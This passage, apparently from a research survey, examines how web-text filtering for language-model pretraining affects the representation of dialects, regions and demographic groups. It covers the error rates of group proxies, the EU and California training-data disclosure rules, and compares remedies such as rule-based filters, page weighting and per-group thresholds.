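The signals measure different things, so these figures do not mean that most of the labels are wrong. A Kenyan newspaper might rent a server in Ireland and use publishing software that marks every page as American English. The label "Kenya" would be right even though it matched neither the server's location nor the language tag.

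But the figures do not show that the labels are right either. The team built its table partly from pages' declared language settings, so the locale check is not fully independent, and even the high-confidence labels matched it less than half the time. The two checks also seem to agree with each other but not with the label fairly often. This would be true of about 31% of the high-confidence labels and 49% of the medium-confidence ones if every percentage in a column referred to the same addresses, though the addresses differ somewhat because some lacked one of the signals. Those labels may be wrong, or many correctly labelled sites may use an American server and an American default setting. People who know the sites would have to read a sample to find out.

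The confidence levels contain some information, since all three signals differ on a larger share of addresses as confidence falls. The labels can suggest where a corpus may have too little text, but they can't show who wrote it. Al Ghussin and colleagues give the same warning and describe the labels as weak metadata for auditing.

The team also sorted the topics of documents into 14 cultural categories, such as values, dialects and social relationships. Every region had text in every category, but 21% of the combinations of region and category had no benchmark for testing models. Full text coverage was almost guaranteed, because a region needed only 50 documents per category and the software spread each topic across all 14. At the finer scale of languages within individual countries, 7.7% of the combinations of language, country and category had neither text nor a benchmark. That share rose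 to 37.6% when the team assigned each topic to only one category.

People also found the categories hard to apply. Two annotators had a kappa of only 0.25, and the software chose the category they agreed on for just 22% of topics. The differences between countries are more convincing, because the mix of categories differed far more between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and between Indian and American English, than between random halves of one country's documents. An audit that only separates documents by language would miss these differences.

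FineWeb-CLaR describes documents that had already passed FineWeb's and FineWeb2's filters, so it does not show which regions lost the most pages. Its method needs only an address, so researchers could also run it on the unfiltered crawl.

### Whom does each group proxy miss?

The regional label is a proxy for group membership. Its main weakness, shared by the proxies in other audits, is that it can be used to identify only people who leave a particular kind of trace.

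| Proxy | Whom it finds | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect detector | Writers whose text resembles its training examples, such as tweets | Speakers of the dialect who write in standard English |
| Names linked to Wikidata | Well-known people whom a text mentions | Nearly everyone else, including most authors |
| Self-descriptions | Website owners who state their work or role | People who post on other people's sites or keep their identity private |
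| Web addresses | Sites with a recognisable link to a country | Most sites ending in .com, and people who publish on foreign platforms |

Missing some group members can distort an audit because a filter probably treats them differently from the ones the proxy finds. Someone with a personal website and an "about me" page probably writes longer and more polished text than someone who posts only on forums. A retention rate measured on the first person's pages could therefore greatly overstate how much of the second person's writing the filter keeps.

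Proxies also pick up documents that have nothing to do with the group, and these can distort every figure in an audit. Suppose that a corpus has 100 million documents and that 100,000 of them, or 0.1%, are in a certain dialect. A detector finds 60,000 of these and wrongly flags another 140,000. Its recall is 60%, and its precision is 30%, within the range that native speakers found for the AAL detector on C4. An auditor who trusted it would estimate the dialect's share at 0.2%, twice the true figure. In general,

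estimated share = true share × recall / precision

A plausible total does not prove that a detector works. If its recall and precision were both 30%, the estimated total would be exactly right even though 70% of the documents it flagged were false positives.

The retention rate goes wrong in a different way. If r_G is the filter's retention rate for the dialect documents that the detector found and r_F is its rate for the wrongly flagged ones, the auditor will measure

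apparent rate = precision × r_G + (1 − precision) × r_F

Suppose the filter keeps 20% of other documents. In the first case below, it treats the dialect fairly, but the wrongly flagged documents are mostly lists of search terms. In the second, it is biased against the dialect, but the wrongly flagged documents are ordinary prose.

| | Fair filter, junk wrongly flagged | Biased filter, prose wrongly flagged |
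|---|---|---|
| Dialect documents kept, of 60,000 | 12,000 (20%) | 3,000 (5%) |
| Wrongly flagged documents kept, of 140,000 | 2,800 (2%) | 28,000 (20%) |
| Apparent retention rate | 7.4% | 15.5% |
| Apparent rate relative to other documents | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| True rate relative to other documents | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The auditor would accuse the fair filter of severe bias and let the biased one off lightly.

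Readers can correct this error by checking samples of the flagged documents before and after filtering. In the first case, precision rises from 30% to 81% because the filter removes most of the junk. In the second, it falls to 10%. Multiplying the number of flagged documents by the precision at each stage gives the true counts, and therefore the true retention rate, for the dialect documents that the detector can find, but not for those it misses.

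A precision figure from one corpus can't be applied to another. *What's In My Big Data?* searched corpora for phone numbers and checked 100 matches in each. In C4, 92% of the matches were correct, compared with 66% in the English part of mC4 and 7% in a collection of image captions. The native speakers checked the AAL detector only on C4, so their results can't correct the counts for the other 11 corpora in that audit.

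Auditors outside language modelling face the same problem. American regulators and companies sometimes infer people's race from their surname and address to test lenders for discrimination. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that errors in these labels mix the groups together, which tends to shrink the measured gaps, as in the second case above. This can happen even when most labels are correct. In car insurance data from North Carolina, the errors also varied with the racial make-up and wealth of neighbourhoods. Errors that follow such a pattern can enlarge a gap instead, as in the first case.

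### Groups that audits seldom measure

The large audits of web text have no direct measure of the race of the people who wrote it. Class is just as hard to observe, and researchers have relied on substitutes such as house prices near a school. Names do not separate race from class. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which uses names to test language models' decisions for bias, calls them a "thin" signal and acknowledges that they suggest both.

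A text usually doesn't show that its writer is disabled unless the writer mentions it. A search for such mentions would also find text by relatives, doctors, charities and companies selling equipment, so it would measure text about disabled people better than text by them.

Combinations of groups are even harder to audit. If two proxies each find 60% of their group and their errors are independent, together they find only 36% of the people who belong to both. In the example above, if disabled writers wrote 5% of the dialect documents, the corpus would hold 5,000 such documents, and the two proxies together would find about 1,800 of them, along with a much larger number of false matches. Stranisci and Hardmeier could study gender and origin together only because Wikidata records both.

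### Who can carry out an audit?

Outsiders can audit only what developers publish. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) divides current models into three tiers. Developers of closed models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok release neither the parameters nor the data. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek release the parameters but only partial information about the data. A few projects, including OLMo, Apertus and Pythia, also publish the training data and the recipe.

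Audits of whole corpora concentrate on open ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether the filters behind the most widely used models are fairer than the filters used on open corpora, or much worse.

Publishing a corpus does not prove what a model was trained on. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and the order of the calculations, so someone who repeats the training gets a slightly different model and can't rule out that the developer used undisclosed text. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every calculation and published the data, so anyone can rerun a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result is identical. This verifies which text went into training, but not whether the selection was fair.

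Two laws now also require some disclosure from closed developers. One, the European Union's AI Act, obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must list their main datasets and the web domains in the top 10% by amount of content. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A small community's site will usually not be listed. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about unlisted domains from people with a legitimate interest.

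The notice says that information about the general characteristics of the data should help companies that build on a model assess the data's diversity and protect non-discrimination and linguistic and cultural diversity. But providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they give the amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges. They must describe the removal of illegal content and any processing that affects people's legal rights, especially copyright. The European Commission treats "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential, so a summary does not have to include filtering thresholds or retention rates.

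The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) became law in September 2024. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes the amended text as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. It lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources, the approximate number of data points and whether the data contain personal information.

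The ninth item requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, which includes filtering, and for what purpose. A statement that they removed low-quality pages to improve the model would probably be enough. They do not have to describe the filters or what the filters removed, and none of the twelve items mentions languages, dialects, regions or demographic groups.

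## What would make the selection fairer, and at what cost?

Developers who want a corpus to keep more of a group's writing can filter less, use fixed rules instead of learned filters, or judge pages on several properties instead of one. They can also give low-scoring pages a smaller weight instead of dropping them, collect text from chosen sources, or set a separate threshold for each group. Researchers have tested how several of these remedies affect a model's general ability, but hardly ever how they affect any group.

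### Filtering less

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case, in which a model trains on Common Crawl text with no filtering at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's raw pool, which holds 240 trillion, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They also made five filtered versions of the smallest sample:

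| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Stop-word rule only | 50.4% |
| Repetition rules only | 45.3% |
| English detector only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% |

They measured each model's loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six when models were trained with little computing, but the best when they were trained with enough. After long enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with four of the five filtered versions. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

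The DCLM version contained only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on it many times, which might explain its worse results. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried 100 million tokens of DCLM text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample and the looser filters still did better.

The team also deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and real web pages with their words shuffled. Small models got worse, but the gap closed as the models grew. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with shuffled pages in the corpus, even when they outnumbered the intact ones. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

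### When would unfiltered text win at full scale?

With a larger pool, it takes more training for the unfiltered text to outperform the RefinedWeb version. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token one. Larger models needed fewer passes.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to the whole pool. They measured computing in operations (single additions or multiplications), using the standard approximation

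operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

One forecast assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, and another assumes four passes through the pool. Both put the crossing point near 10³⁰ operations. The first would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on some 40 passes through the pool, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

No developer is close to that. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶, according to a discussion of the company's figures in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. The *New York Times* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷, as Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI*. The forecast is about a thousand times that. Epoch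 AI finds that the computing used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years.

The forecast could easily be wrong, because the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. It also compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, so it doesn't show when unfiltered text would beat a corpus chosen by a quality classifier. The experiments also provide little evidence about a pool in which most pages are copies, because a page with ten copies in the full pool would almost never appear twice in such a small sample. Mohri and colleagues do not expect this to change their general conclusion.

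### Would no filter be fairer?

Without filters, every group keeps the share of text it had in the crawl. That share may already be too small, but nothing shrinks it further. The experiments did not measure this benefit. All three test collections are English, two had already been filtered, and none measures how well a model handles a dialect or portrays a group.

The closest direct evidence comes from models trained on images and captions. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which keeping only English captions worsened models' cultural understanding and their performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups, but raised their scores on Western-centred tests.

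Unfiltered text also contains more pornography, abuse and falsehood. Mohri and colleagues argue that a large model can ignore junk but will learn from wrong text that looks sound, such as repeated statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They work out when a filter helps with such text. Suppose a share P of the text relevant to a question is right, and the filter keeps a share T of the right text and F of the wrong text. After filtering, the share that is right follows the same formula as a group's share of a corpus, with T and F as the retention rates, so the filter helps only if F is smaller than T.

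For school and university subjects, P seems to be high. The team had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, check web pages against test questions. On world religions, it found an average of 5.89 pages per question that supported the correct answer and none that contradicted it. On medical genetics, it found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting pages per question.

Text about a stigmatised group could be much less reliable. Suppose 60% of it is accurate, and a quality filter keeps 5% of the accurate text and 10% of the inaccurate text. This could happen if much of the accurate text were informal posts by members of the group, while outsiders wrote the inaccurate text in polished prose. The accurate share would fall to 43%, so it would be better not to filter. If the two rates were swapped, the share would rise to 75% and the filter would be worth using.

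A developer with an ordinary budget can still loosen a filter's threshold, which can sometimes make the selection fairer without making the model worse. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, keeping 15% of pages instead of 10% improved results in Spanish and French, and some of the largest gains were on Include, a test that covers regional knowledge.

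### Using rules instead of learned filters

Some developers keep their filters but avoid classifiers. The RefinedWeb team selected text with rules because a machine-learned quality filter might add its own biases. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for cleaning most of their corpus with rules. Bilibili, a Chinese video company, used the corpus, 2.8 trillion tokens of mainly Chinese and English text, to train its model Index-1.9B. The team trained classifiers only for text that the rules could not handle reliably, and applied them cautiously.

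Rules have an advantage over classifiers because anyone can read them. A critic can see that a limit on repeated lines will remove songs, and a developer can change the limit. Nobody can read a classifier in the same way to find out why it gave a tea review a low score.

Avoiding classifiers appears to protect some writing in African American Language (AAL). In the audit by Deas and colleagues, the share of documents labelled AAL was roughly ten times as high in RefinedWeb as in DCLM. DCLM's pipeline starts with rules modelled on RefinedWeb's and then adds a classifier, so the classifier probably caused much of the difference. But many of the documents labelled AAL are lists of search terms, which a good filter ought to remove.

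Making the selection fairer would reduce the model's general ability. The DCLM team's tests showed that adding a classifier to the filtering rules can greatly raise a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Few developers would give up that gain for a fairness benefit they had not measured.

Index-1.9B's scores do not show that rules are enough, because instruction-style examples in the late stage of pretraining raised its average by about 14 points. The model averaged 64.9 on six standard tests, close to the 65.2 of Qwen2-1.5B, an older Chinese model of similar size. A twin that Bilibili trained without those examples averaged only 50.6. The report does not compare rules with classifiers on the same text or measure the bias that Bilibili wanted to avoid.

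### Judging pages by several properties

A single score doesn't show why a page was rejected. The AI company ellamind has built a set of small language models, covering 57 languages, that instead label each page on 18 properties. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) lists properties such as writing quality, information density, depth of reasoning, commercial bias, safety, personal information, and the regions and countries to which a page is relevant.

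A developer can combine these labels freely. One rule might keep any informative, non-promotional page, however it is written. Another might keep more pages about countries that the corpus barely covers. Under the labelling guide, a page's language does not determine its region, so a Spanish article about Asian markets does not count as Latin American.

Idahl and colleagues used the labels to compare the German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish parts of FineWeb2. The same pipeline had produced quite different collections. Commercial bias and information density varied most between languages, while educational value and depth of reasoning were more uniform. The team thinks the differences probably come from each language's web and not from the pipeline. A limit on commercial text that suits one language could therefore remove too much in another.

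Sources within a language can differ even more. The models rated 21.4% of German documents extracted from PDFs as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4% of the German pages in FineWeb2.

Labelling is affordable for a large developer. The largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, takes 10.3 hours on one H100 processor to label a million documents. Labelling the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's pool after deduplication would therefore take about 100,000 H100 hours. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use, that would cost $200,000, or about 7% of their estimate of the cost of training their largest Olmo 3 model. Some developers won't have to pay this, because ellamind has published labels for three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages.

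The accuracy of the labels is less clear. Large commercial models labelled the training examples, and the team measured accuracy by agreement with another such model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If all these models underrate writing in dialect, the test would not reveal it. None of the labelled properties covers dialect or authorship, so a developer who filtered on writing quality could repeat the old bias. The team has not yet trained a model on text selected with the labels.

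### Recovering useful pages from low-scoring text

In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Amazon researchers Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of training test with a different set of labels. They started with a web corpus that three quality classifiers had sorted into 200 levels. Developers would normally train mostly on level 200, but the team looked for useful pages in levels 191–199 and in levels 150–190, which many pipelines discard.

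They used 14 labels. Two were new: *timeliness*, which runs from breaking news to knowledge that does not date, and *cultural specificity*, which runs from local notices and restaurant reviews to mathematics. Testing every combination of labels would have taken thousands of training runs, so the search had two steps:

1. They trained small models on pages with one value of one label, such as "no reasoning", and ranked the values by the models' results.
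2. They built 12 combined filters from the best five labels and tested each in the same way.

The best filter kept pages that were written for readers with some education, required several steps of reasoning and would not go out of date. It kept 10.3% of the text in levels 191–199. The table compares models trained on the recovered pages with one trained on all of level 200. The figures are differences in loss on correct answers, so a negative figure is an improvement.

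| Test | Recovered from levels 191–199 | Recovered from levels 150–190 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −2.5% | +18% |
| Harder mathematics (Minerva-Math) | −10.9% | +14% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −13.7% | −12.3% |
| Programming (MBPP) | −13.7% | −11.1% |

Low-scoring text evidently contains much worth keeping, but the pages recovered from levels 191–199 gave slightly worse MMLU results than level 200.

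These filters recover explanations and tutorials, but they could make a corpus less representative. When Varshney and colleagues kept only pages with no ties to any culture, their models improved at mathematics and programming but got slightly worse on MMLU, which includes law, social science and regional history. A developer who cared only about mathematics and programming would delete the local news, festival reports and public notices in which many communities appear. The team suggests using the same label for the opposite purpose, to find local knowledge in languages other than English.

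Keeping some time-sensitive text gives up only part of the gain from removing it. Training only on text that does not go out of date lowered the loss on Minerva-Math by 11.8%. A mixture in which 10% of the text was highly or mostly time-sensitive, close to the natural share of 11.7%, lowered it by 7.8%, about two-thirds as much. These were small runs on mainly English text, and the team did not test for effects on any group.

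### Weighting pages instead of dropping them

A threshold treats a page just below it as worthless. Olmo 3's pipeline, described by Ettinger and colleagues, varies the number of times that training uses a page:

1. A classifier sorts the web pages into 24 topics.
2. Within each topic, the pipeline ranks the pages by quality score and cuts the ranking into 20 equal tiers, which gives 480 groups of pages.
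3. Experiments with many 30-million-parameter models decide how much of the corpus each topic should supply.
4. For each topic, a curve sets the number of copies for each tier. In one example, training skips the bottom 40% and uses the top 5% seven times.

Ranking pages within topics removes one source of unfairness, because a home inspector's page competes with other pages on the same subject instead of with journalism. But the third step sets how much weight each subject gets, and for Olmo 3 it strongly favoured science and software. The chosen mix improved a 1-billion-parameter model's predictions on most of the 54 test tasks and made them slightly worse on 13.

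Weighting helps a group less when its pages rank low *within* a topic. Suppose 60% of a group's pages are in the bottom 40% of the ranking, 33% in the next 35%, 6% in the next 20% and 1% in the top 5%. The table compares four rules for using the ranking. Each rule uses every page above the bottom 40% once unless stated otherwise.

| Rule | Average copies, other pages | Average copies, group's pages | Ratio |
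|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top quarter | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Skip the bottom 40%, use the top 5% seven times | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| The same, but keep a random quarter of the bottom 40% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Use every page once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, weighting reduces the group's relative share much less than a strict threshold does, but the repeated pages still halve it. Keeping a random sample of the bottom tiers helps somewhat, and that sample makes up a tenth of the resulting corpus. GPT-3's filter similarly gave even the lowest-scoring page a small chance of being kept.

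A developer could also use the method to favour a group on purpose. The preferred mix depends on the tests, so adding conversations in AAL to them would make the search select for topics and sources that help a model predict those conversations. The team did not try this with a dialect. This approach would work poorly if the dialect were spread thinly across all topics and sources, because the search can only choose among those.

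### Choosing the sources directly

The GPT-NL project, which the Dutch government funds, builds its corpus from named collections. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part, which has 36 billion tokens of Dutch and roughly 490 billion of English, German, Danish and computer code. The project accepts only text that is in the public domain or has a licence that allows any use and requires at most a credit to the author. This rules out Wikipedia, whose licence requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms.

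Before a collection enters the corpus, software scores a sample for language and for 11 properties such as repeated lines. Staff read examples on either side of each threshold and then adjust the thresholds for that collection. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of dialect, which a language detector may rate as "less Dutch" and remove. Adjusting thresholds by collection can protect a dialect without anyone having to label individual speakers.

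Requiring permission greatly reduced the amount of usable text. For the web portion, the project searched seven crawls for pages with open licences and found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch. It then kept only sites whose licence a person had checked, which left about 40 million tokens, or one in 70. The whole public corpus, including code, is about one-fortieth the size of a 20-trillion-token corpus.

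Lawful text also comes from a narrow set of writers. Almost two-thirds of the Dutch tokens come from documents by the Dutch government, parliament, local councils and courts. Another 17% come from YouTube transcripts machine-translated from English and Spanish, which add a variety of speakers but don't show how Dutch people talk. The project has licensed a further 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and others, but outsiders cannot inspect that text.

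A copyright holder's consent is also different from the consent of the people mentioned in a document. The corpus includes more than 750,000 court rulings. Software replaces personal details, and a check of 100 documents found no missed details. By the rule of three used earlier for random samples, that result is compatible with misses in up to 3% of documents. If that rate also applied to the court rulings, more than 20,000 of them could contain personal details that the software missed.

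Misportrayal is a risk too. The archive collections are at least a century old, and van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that they contain a lot of harmful material. The team kept the collections for their historical value and plans to repeat risky ones less often in training. A model could still learn colonial-era officials' descriptions of the people they ruled, with few accounts by those people themselves. The paper does not report tests of a model trained on the corpus.

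Communities could fill such gaps themselves, as speakers did in part for ROOTS, the BigScience corpus, but they would need a great deal of text. To supply 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token corpus, a community would need 20 billion tokens, or 5 billion if training used each one four times. Even 5 billion tokens is over 400,000 hours of transcribed speech at 150 words a minute. A much smaller collection might still be useful for choosing thresholds, training filters or testing models.

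### Setting a threshold for each group

The most direct remedy is to lower the threshold for a group whose pages score lower. In the earlier example, where two groups' average scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold that kept 10% of group A's pages kept 5.7% of group B's. Lowering B's threshold by that difference would keep 10% of each group's pages.

This would hardly change the corpus as a whole. If B wrote 1% of the pages, the extra pages would make up about 0.4% of the resulting corpus, too little to have much effect on average test scores.

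The software has to identify B's pages, which is difficult. If only 30% of the pages a dialect detector flags are in the dialect, most of the extra pages will be something else, and the dialect pages it misses will still be held to the old threshold. Larger gaps in scores make this worse. To equalise the rates for AAL-like text in FineWeb-Edu, where the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, a developer would have to accept flagged pages that score slightly below the average for the whole crawl, and many of these would be lists of search terms. Labelling billions of pages by their authors' presumed race would also create a sensitive database, which is one reason to label dialects or sources instead.

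No published pretraining corpus seems to have thresholds set by dialect or demographic group. The closest precedent is *FineWeb2*, which sets them by language. It chose the method for its rules by training 207 test models on 29 billion tokens each. The models were small, but that is about 6 trillion tokens, as many as in Olmo 3's training mix. Doing the same for dialects would also require a good test for each one, and few exist.

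Developers could instead correct the classifier before they use it. Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average error, so a rare dialect has little effect on it. If standard English makes up 95% of the examples with an error of 0.2, and a dialect makes up the rest with an error of 0.6, the average is only 0.22. GroupDRO minimises the error of the worst-served group, which here is the dialect's 0.6. It needs group labels for the training examples but not for the billions of pages that the classifier later scores.

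*Not Safe for All* (2026) applies GroupDRO to safety filters for image generators. Its 12 groups are the toxic and the harmless examples in each of six varieties of English. The paper also trains a filter on equal amounts of each variety, but describes this as infeasible in practice for marginalised dialects because too little data exists. A quality classifier for web pages would face the same shortage, though it would need only thousands of examples.

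### How the remedies compare

Developers can combine these remedies, but a later step cannot restore text that an earlier one removed. For example, lowering the quality threshold for a dialect will not recover a song in that dialect that the repetition rule has already dropped.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | The crawl's own balance of groups, topics and languages | About 10³⁰ operations, by forecast, and more abuse and spam in the corpus | On models of up to 7 billion parameters, for general ability only |
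| Looser thresholds | Some of the writing just below the cut-off | Little or nothing in some languages, lower scores in others | For general ability in several languages |
| Rules instead of classifiers | Informal prose that a classifier would mark down | Large gains on knowledge tests; rules still remove verse and lists | Often for general ability; AAL counts give indirect evidence on fairness |
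| Several labels per page | Pages that fail on only one measure, and text about neglected regions | About $200,000 for a pool the size of Olmo 3's | propella-1's labels not yet tested by training a model |
| Recovery of low-scoring pages | Useful explanations that a single score misses | Many small training runs, and possibly local and topical text | In small runs, for mathematics, coding and knowledge |
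| Weighting within topics | Subjects that score poorly overall | Many small training runs, and repetition of top-scoring text | For general ability, and used to train Olmo 3 |
| Chosen sources | Owners' consent, known origins and, with care, dialects | Staff time, a far smaller corpus and mostly formal language | ROOTS and GPT-NL show that it is possible, but not that it is fairer |
| Thresholds for each group | The group's share of the corpus | Reliable group labels and a test for each group | By language only |
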